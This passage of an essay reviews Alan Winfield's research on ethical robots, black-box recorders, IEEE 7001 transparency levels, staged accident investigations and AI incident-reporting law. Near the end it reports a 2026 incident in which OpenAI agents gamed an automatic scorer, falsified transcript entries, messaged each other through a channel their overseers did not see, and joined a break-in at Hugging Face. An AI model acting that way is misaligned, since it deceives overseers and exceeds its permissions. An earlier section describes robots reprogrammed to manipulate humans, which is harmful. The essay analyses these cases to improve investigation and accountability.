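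In the first trial, the ethical robot was alone and steered round the hole every time. In the second, one proxy human headed for the hole. The ethical robot left its path to block the proxy human, whose own obstacle avoidance then turned it away from the hole. This worked in every run, but the paper does not give the number of runs for either trial.

The third trial had two proxy humans, both heading for the hole and equally far from it. In 33 runs, the ethical robot rescued one of them 16 times, both three times and neither 14 times. In some of the failures, it had time to reach one proxy human but dithered between the two until it was too late to save either.

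The robot dithered because its engine makes a new decision every half second, with no memory of the last one. The two proxy humans were in equal danger and the rule gave no reason to prefer either, so a tiny change in position could reverse the choice. Random variation also explains the successes, because the robots never started at exactly the same place or time, and sometimes the engine happened to detect danger to one proxy human first.

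Winfield and colleagues could easily have added a tie-breaking rule, but they left it out because they thought the choice of whom to save should be made on ethical grounds and not by engineers. This is a good reason not to hide a moral choice in the code, but there is also a moral case for including a rule, since nearly any tie-breaker would have saved more proxy humans than the robot did by dithering.

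### From safety to storytelling

Later experiments used NAO robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, based their approach on a psychological theory that thinking uses the same processes as perceiving and acting, but without the movement. They ran four experiments to test whether their robot would put Asimov's laws in the right order. The robot avoided a dangerous spot when left to itself, but went there when a proxy human ordered it to. It also walked towards danger to block a proxy human's path. When ordered to go elsewhere, it carried out the rescue first and then obeyed.

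To stop the NAO robot from switching between actions of almost equal value, the researchers had it act only when the best option beat the next best by a clear margin. With two proxy humans in danger, it still changed its decision in three of five runs, and Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, called it "pathologically indecisive".

Winfield argues in the 2018 paper that a consequence engine gives a robot a simple theory of mind, which is the ability to predict what oneself and others will do. He realised this only after running the experiments, which he had designed for other purposes. In one, a robot with the engine had to get down a corridor past five robots that moved without regard to it. Anticipating their movements cut to zero the chance that one would come too close, but Scientific American reported that the robot took 50% longer than when it went straight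 through. In another, two robots with engines approached each other head-on. They passed easily in four runs out of five, but in the fifth they both stepped the same way and did the awkward dance that people do on pavements.

In both cases the robot modelled the others as objects that keep going in a straight line unless something is in the way, which is closer to a theory of motion than a theory of mind. The NAO experiments went slightly further, because in some of them the robot could call out "danger!" If the proxy human replied that it understood, the robot reclassified the proxy from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it carry on.

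The best evidence of something like mind-reading comes from an imitation experiment in which one robot watched another take a detour to its goal. If an obstacle had blocked the direct route, the watcher went straight to the goal. If the direct route had been clear, it copied the detour, having inferred that the other robot meant to go that way.

Storytelling is still a proposal. A robot would describe one of its simulations aloud ("if I turned left, I would collide with the wall") and a second robot would run the story through its own engine. *Experiments in artificial culture*, a later paper, suggests letting a group of robots retell the stories to see how the stories change. Winfield also thinks storytelling could help an elderly person learn to predict her care robot's behaviour, because she could ask it why it had just done something or what it would do if she fell.

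### The dark side of ethical robots

A robot that can predict what will harm a person could also use that prediction to cause harm. Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018) with a version of the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. They imagined a robot assistant called Walter, whose X-ray vision lets it see the ball and point out the right cup.

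In the laboratory, two NAO robots played the assistant and the human, and two marked places on the floor stood for the cups. Only the assistant knew which was correct. It could do nothing, walk to either place, or point to either one, and it assumed that the human would go wherever it pointed. It predicted where each of them would end up and gave each a score:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres from the wrong place. The score is about 0.08 for someone standing on the wrong place and 0.92 for someone half a metre away. The assistant then chose the action with the highest value, and what counted as value depended on one line of code:

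| Version | Value | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Pointed to the correct place if the human was going wrong |
| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the correct place itself, whatever the human wanted |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Pointed to the wrong place if the human was going right |

Vanderelst and Winfield say the result is hardly surprising, because ethical and unethical behaviour need the same abilities. They worry about three ways robots could be made to behave unethically outside the laboratory. A manufacturer might secretly program a robot to exploit its users, as Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions. Users or technicians might change a robot's ethical settings, by mistake or on purpose. Worst of all, hackers might turn a whole fleet of driverless cars into weapons. Encrypting the robot's rules and checking them against a secure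 server would help, but neither would stop a determined attacker who stole the keys. They conclude that, even with strong governance, the risks raise "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into real safety-critical robots.

This weakness seems to affect any robot that predicts what people will do and picks its actions by a single score, not only ethical ones. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that hackers can attack any robot, but argue that explicit ethics makes a robot "uniquely vulnerable" because it concentrates the robot's behaviour in a few rules. They did not test this by trying to corrupt a robot without ethics. The robot in the corridor had no ethical rules, only a score for keeping its distance, and reversing that score would presumably make it chase people.

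They have a stronger point about knowledge. A more ethical robot would need to understand people's preferences, emotions and weaknesses, and someone who wanted to hurt those people could use that knowledge. But a companion robot needs much of the same knowledge to be good company, and a driverless car has to predict what pedestrians will do whether or not it has any ethics. Removing the ethical rule from these machines would leave the dangerous knowledge in place. The argument is strongest where designers would add the ability to predict people only to make a robot ethical.

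### Is it ethics or just safety?

Some critics say that Winfield's robots are not ethical, and that the consequence engine is only safety engineering with a wider scope. The 2019 paper calls this the "safety plus" objection. Winfield and colleagues reply that someone who stops a child from falling into a hole keeps her safe and also does something moral, because of the intention behind the act. They argue that a robot has no intentions of its own but puts its designers' good intentions into practice.

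This reply would apply equally to a guard rail, whose designer also has good intentions. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper offered a more modest defence in comments included in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015). She pointed out that the robot is built on consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences decide whether it is right. Most moral philosophers think consequences matter at least somewhat, so Winfield can say that the robot takes account of one kind of moral consideration without claiming that it can work out the right thing to do overall. Unlike a guard rail, the robot compares harm to a person with harm to itself.

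The difference from ordinary safety engineering also matters in practice, because the ethical version of the consequence engine can send a robot into someone's path. If it wrongly predicts a fall, the robot will obstruct a person who was never in danger, which it would not have done without the engine. Winfield (2014) argued in *Robots with Internal Models* that a consequence engine cannot make a robot less safe, but his reason was that the engine only rules actions out. If it wrongly passes a dangerous action, the robot would have been free to take that action anyway. In a Robohub post he likewise described the engine as a governor that tells the robot what not to do.

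### Should anyone build one?

Moor thought the case for trying to build ethical robots was strong. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, he asked, "Can we afford not to try?" Winfield once agreed, accepting in an early keynote, summarised in Robohub's *Ethical robots*, that people have an ethical duty to try to build moral machines. The 2018 experiment made him doubt this, and by 2019 he and his co-authors had written that it was "by no means clear" that anyone should build explicitly ethical machines, even if they can.

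In their 2019 paper, Winfield and colleagues recommend that all AI systems capable of harm should be implicit ethical agents, which designers can achieve through ethical risk assessment. Explicit ethical agents bring extra risks because they might fail or be corrupted, impose one set of values at the expense of others, or weaken people's own moral agency. Winfield and colleagues therefore propose two further safeguards for them. A panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and representatives of civil society should examine the machine's rules, or the cases it learns from. The machine should also log every ethical decision, and during a probationary period reviewers should check all of these decisions, not only those that led to harm.

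They also reject the popular idea that a driverless car should be able to decide whom to kill in an unavoidable crash. No machine can reliably perceive and resolve such a dilemma on a real road, and even if one could, society would first have to agree on the rules.

Winfield's current answer, given in the title of his 2025 keynote, is that we probably shouldn't build ethical robots. The robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey reached a similar view by a different argument. According to Conscious Entities' *Do We Need Ethical AI?* (2019), she sees a choice between making robots good enough to trust with moral decisions and keeping them away from such decisions, and she prefers the second. Keeping them away is difficult, though, because driverless cars are moral agents by default. In practice, Winfield's position means building careful implicit agents and leaving the moral reasoning to their designers.

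### Self-awareness and moral status

None of this requires a robot to feel anything. Winfield told the World Economic Forum that "we call it an ethical zombie" because the robot behaves ethically only as its programmers intended (Hutt, 2016, *How to build an ethical robot*). According to the 2019 paper, a full ethical agent, by contrast, would need consciousness, intentionality and free will, and almost certainly human-equivalent AI.

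In *Robots with Internal Models*, Winfield makes the somewhat bolder claim that a robot with a self-model is "minimally self-aware", because the model supplies the self and the robot uses it to choose what to do. He adds that such a robot would have no sentience and would fail the mirror test, which checks whether an animal recognises its own reflection. He also says that self-awareness has to show in how a robot responds to new situations that nobody programmed it for. The 2014 e-puck did not meet that standard, because its world model was fixed in advance and it could not respond to changes in its surroundings. A self-model may therefore be necessary for self-awareness in his sense, but not sufficient.

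He is more tentative about consciousness. In a blog post, Winfield (2018) called his theory-of-mind paper his first contribution to the literature on machine consciousness, and said that theory of mind is not consciousness but is "deeply implicated" in it. He has no such doubts about current robots, and told Create Digital, an engineering magazine, that he gets very angry with colleagues who build lifelike androids, because the body suggests a mind that the machine does not have. Yet in *You really need to know what your bot(s) are thinking about you*, he says that a good artificial companion would need to behave as if it had feelings. It is hard to see how a companion could do this well without the kind of deception that he and Winkle tried to design out of RoboTed.

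The 2019 paper lists accidentally creating machines with moral claims of their own among the risks of machine ethics. Winfield argues for treating today's AI kindly even if it has no such claims. In his Swindon talk, he approved of people who say "please" to chatbots, for the reason Kant gave against kicking a dog: someone who gets into the habit of unkindness may go on to be unkind to people.

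## How would he find out why a robot or an AI did harm?

In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) use an invented case to show how hard it would be to find out why a robot failed to help someone. Rose is an elderly woman whose robot fetches her drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and should call for help if she falls. One day a neighbour finds her lying on the floor, too weak to shout. The robot is wandering around the flat and has not called anyone. Her family would depend on the goodwill of the manufacturer, which might have no means of investigating.

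They want people to investigate accidents with social robots as rigorously as air and rail accidents, by asking three questions:

1. What happened?
2. Why did it happen?
3. What should change to prevent it from happening again?

None of these is about who is to blame. Air accident investigators collect evidence to improve safety, and aviation rules stop others from using it to punish staff or sue companies. The investigators need people to talk, and people who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet.

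### What went wrong in Rose's flat

The fictional investigators interview Rose, her neighbour, a paramedic and the cleaner, and copy the last 24 hours of data from a recorder in the robot. They then draw a graph of causes and test each link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one.

They find two accidents. Rose fell because she had climbed on a chair to reach a high cupboard, which had nothing to do with the robot. The robot then failed to raise the alarm, mainly because it kept losing its wireless connection to the hub that linked it to the flat's fall sensors. Its own sensors were also faulty, almost certainly because the cleaner regularly wiped it with disinfectant, as the retirement complex required. Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, but it also relied on the hub and would have failed anyway. The robot had repeatedly asked aloud for help with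 its connection, but Rose probably did not understand the problem.

The investigators mainly recommend giving the robot a second way to communicate and having it alert an engineer instead of Rose. If they had been looking for someone to blame, they might have stopped at the cleaner, who was following instructions, and left the hub as a single point of failure.

Winfield and colleagues wrote both the evidence and the solution, so the story illustrates their method but doesn't test it. It still shows why they want a recorder, since none of the witnesses knew that the connection had failed. They admit that Britain has no agency to call after such an accident. The regulators for care homes and workplaces probably lack the expertise, and would need to set up robot accident branches. The proposed team has three independent experts, a manager from the place where the accident happened and an engineer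 from the manufacturer. The manager and the engineer know the most about the robot and its surroundings, but their employers also have the most to lose from the team's findings.

### The ethical black box

The recorder in Rose's robot is an ethical black box, the robot's equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed it in *The case for an ethical black box*, arguing that it would help investigators discover why a robot caused an accident and so establish who is accountable. Establishing accountability is hard to reconcile with keeping learning apart from blame, because a log that helps safety investigators is also useful to a lawyer. A robot accident agency would need rules about who may see the log.

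Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published a draft standard for the device, which can be a separate unit or a piece of software. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so that recording cannot affect what the robot does. The box holds three types of record, all with the date and time:

- One "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it.
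- One "data data" record gives the number of records in the box and the times of the oldest and newest.
- Many "robot data" records hold the sensor readings, motor positions, camera images, sounds, commands and replies.

When the box is full, each new robot data record overwrites the oldest. One field holds a code for the robot's latest decision, with space for the reason. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and logs the reason "obstacle detected".

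Winfield and colleagues also want the box to help a robot answer when its user asks, "Why did you just do that?" They admit in a footnote that this breaks the one-way rule, because the robot would have to read its own log. Keeping a separate copy of the latest decisions outside the box would probably avoid the conflict.

The draft also makes the decision field optional, along with the fields for every sensor and motor, so a box that recorded little more than the robot's clock would comply. The suggested default is to log motors and short-range sensors every two seconds. Winfield's own ethical robot could change its decision every half second, so the log would miss three out of four decisions, including most of the dithering. Each record ends with a checksum, a number computed from its contents that reveals accidental damage. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic type, which gives little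 protection against deliberate changes because anyone who alters a record could compute a new checksum.

### IEEE 7001: how transparent is transparent enough?

A recorder helps investigators, but other people need different information. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft transparency standard that Winfield's working group wrote. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form the stakeholder can understand. The standard covers robots as well as software such as chatbots and loan recommendation systems.

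It names five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For each group, a system gets a level from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable). An assessor only has to decide whether the feature that a level requires is present. For accident investigators, the levels for robots are as follows, in slightly shortened form:

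| Level | What the robot or its designers must provide |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident, and can play it back |
| 2 | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs, with dates and times |
| 3 | A log that also includes high-level decisions and follows an existing open or industry standard |
| 4 | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
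| 5 | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

These levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also meet levels 1 to 3. The levels for users, which are not cumulative, start with a manual (level 1) and an interactive guide (level 2). At level 3 the robot can explain what it just did, and at level 4 it can say what it would do in an imagined situation. Level 5 for users is undefined.

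Designers can use the standard to assess a finished product or to specify a new one. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the second use with nextVac, a fictional maker of domestic robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell one to hospitals and care homes:

| Group | Level | What nextVac plans to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual and an interactive online guide |
| General public | 1 and 2 | An obviously mechanical design, lights and sounds that show what the robot is doing, and public information about its sensors and data |
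| Safety certifiers | 3 | Safety certification, a description of how the company validated the robot, and a simulation of it |
| Accident investigators | 3 | A log that includes high-level decisions but no personal data |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and audit trails for all three |

The company also has to justify not recording more. For instance, it decides against logging reasons because the cleaner has only a few behaviours and does not learn. This requirement is probably the most useful part of the exercise, since it makes designers think about information they would otherwise leave out by default.

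Level 3, in the investigators' row, is hard to achieve because it requires a log that follows an existing standard, and Winfield and colleagues say that no such standard yet existed for robots in general. The 2022 draft was a first step towards one. Level 3 also includes level 1, a recording of the robot's surroundings, which in a hospital would include patients. nextVac would have to make this recording without collecting personal data, perhaps by using distance sensors instead of cameras.

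A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for only one group. A robot with a suitable user manual therefore complies, even if nobody could investigate an accident involving it. Winfield and colleagues say that claiming compliance without further detail would be misleading, and that companies should state the level for every group. They leave the choice of levels to an ethical risk assessment, so a company that judges its own risks leniently can set a low target.

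Winfield and colleagues admit that some of the higher levels require techniques that were not ready in 2021, such as robots that answer "why" and "what if" questions. Chatbots now answer such questions fluently, but under the standard's definition an answer counts only if it is honest and bears on the real causes. That is difficult to check in a neural network, because engineers can inspect every part of one and still not understand its behaviour. Explanations can also reveal private information, and they cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model.

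The IEEE published the final standard as IEEE 7001-2021, but there is little evidence that companies use it. Researchers know about it. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes both uses, and the survey *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists it in its references. But no company appears to have published an assessment of a real product. *IEEE CertifAIEd*, IEEE SA's web page for a certification scheme, lists transparency among the scheme's four criteria and quotes a satisfied official from the City of Vienna. However, the scheme's transparency criteria are in a separate document, which IEEE SA (2022) labels "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD", so a certificate does not show that a product meets IEEE 7001.

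### Staging an accident

Winfield and his colleagues tested their investigation method by staging accidents in a research project called RoboTIPS. According to RoboTIPS, the first, in July 2022, involved a care robot. The second, in June 2023, concerned a girl's distressing attachment to a robot dog with a software virus, and for ethical reasons the team staged only the investigation. The third took place in Bristol on 21 February 2024 and involved an exoskeleton, a powered suit that helps the wearer lift things.

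*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident in which volunteers played the parts without scripted lines, and most knew only their own role. Paul, a warehouse worker wearing the exoskeleton, quarrels with his colleague Mike, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the suit's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and keeps lifting boxes unsupervised until one falls on his face and knocks him out.

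Two investigators, who had seen none of this, inspected the scene, interviewed the witnesses and examined the log. The black box was designed to record 12 values every second. Six came from the muscle sensors and the signals that drove the elbows, and six were the position, torque and temperature of the elbows. Because of a fault that day, it recorded no muscle-sensor data.

The investigators could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that he had not, but without the muscle data they had low confidence in this. They had high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power in the second accident, because all the values had dropped to zero when Paul fell. The team had in fact disconnected the power as part of the plot.

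The investigators' recommendations included a fail-safe for power cuts and an alarm for failed muscle sensors. The paper calls the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss, but also says that a row of zeros could mean the recorder had failed. The investigators therefore suggested adding a "heartbeat", a regular signal that the robot is switched on and working. They also found the data hard to read and wanted software to plot it or play it back, as level 5 of IEEE 7001 requires.

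A single staged accident can show that the method is workable and reveal practical problems such as these, but not how much the black box helped, because no second team investigated the same accident without it. Winfield and colleagues conclude that the box played a "critical role", but the witnesses had already suggested a fault. Paul said that the suit had stopped responding, and in the scenario the paramedic could not move his arm because it was so stiff. The log probably helped by providing evidence against the manager's theory that Paul had been upset and made a wrong movement.

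The lead investigator was also unusually well qualified. Winfield (2024), in *New paper*, says that Carl Macrae, an authority on accidents in aviation and healthcare, led all three investigations. Macrae had helped to write the method they were testing. A much better test would give the same witnesses to several teams, some with the log and some without it. This would be feasible because the organisers know the cause of the accident.

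### Investigating 1,200 software agents

Investigators can ask the same three questions about a software agent. The OpenAI agents behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face were supposed to work separately. Many whose tasks proved impossible began looking for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

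Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies on two main sets of records. One contains more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. The other has about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did, including the reasoning they wrote as they worked. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

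These records are much richer than anything a robot's black box would hold, since the written reasoning often shows why an agent joined in. But the transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. For investigators, IEEE 7001 requires dates and times at level 2 but doesn't require reasons until level 4. Because the levels are cumulative, a robot with equivalent records would not get past level 1, which seems too harsh for evidence this useful.

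More seriously, the agents tampered with the evidence. They found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another, so that the scorer would treat their tasks as properly solved. About 7% of the transcripts contain false entries of this kind. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler false entries.

Winfield's one-way rule would not have prevented this. It stops the box from affecting the robot, but the box still records whatever the robot's controller sends. Software agents need a recorder that they cannot reach. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose that every agent sign its messages cryptographically and that a shared record make later changes detectable. They acknowledge that their system cannot detect influence that passes outside the recorded channel, and the OpenAI agents had set up their own channel. Unlike Winfield, Du and Chen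 want to calculate how responsible each party was.

The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

The investigators answered the first of Winfield's questions fairly fully and the second in part. They explained what the agents were trying to do and how the impossible tasks had encouraged them, but not how training had produced agents that would behave this way. They did not answer the third question because OpenAI's planned remedies were outside the scope of the investigation. OpenAI had agreed that scope with METR, set the dates and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the report mentions any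 important removals. It also admits that, while drafting, it kept in mind the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations that look for root causes and check whether the developer's remedies address them.

### Who has to report an incident?

METR could investigate only because OpenAI gave it access, and the public knew about the attack only because the two companies disclosed it. In his Swindon talk, Winfield recommended a public database of AI incidents but said it shows only a small part of the problem, because it depends on cases that reach the media. This is a good argument for the mandatory reporting he lobbied for in Paris, where he and a colleague also presented the RoboTIPS work.

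Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three laws define such an incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

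Arnold and Llerena concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was arguably not reportable. Mission Local reported that a California emergency services official agreed, telling a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI then asked for a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

This threshold is very high by aviation standards. Airlines investigate near misses as well as crashes, and Winfield and colleagues want a record of every robot accident and near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, also considers how to report near misses and learn from the reports. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of anything unexpected that reveals dangerous capabilities or a security failure, even if nobody is hurt.

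The current laws also do little to spread what companies learn. Arnold and Llerena say that a report needs little more than a date and a short summary. CalMatters (2025) notes that the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests and that companies can have trade secrets removed before legislators see them, although the state will start publishing a report about the incidents in 2027. Some secrecy may encourage companies to be frank, as it does in aviation. But airlines also share their safety data with one another, on the principle that "anybody's accident is everybody's accident", whereas AI developers cannot read the summaries that other companies submit.
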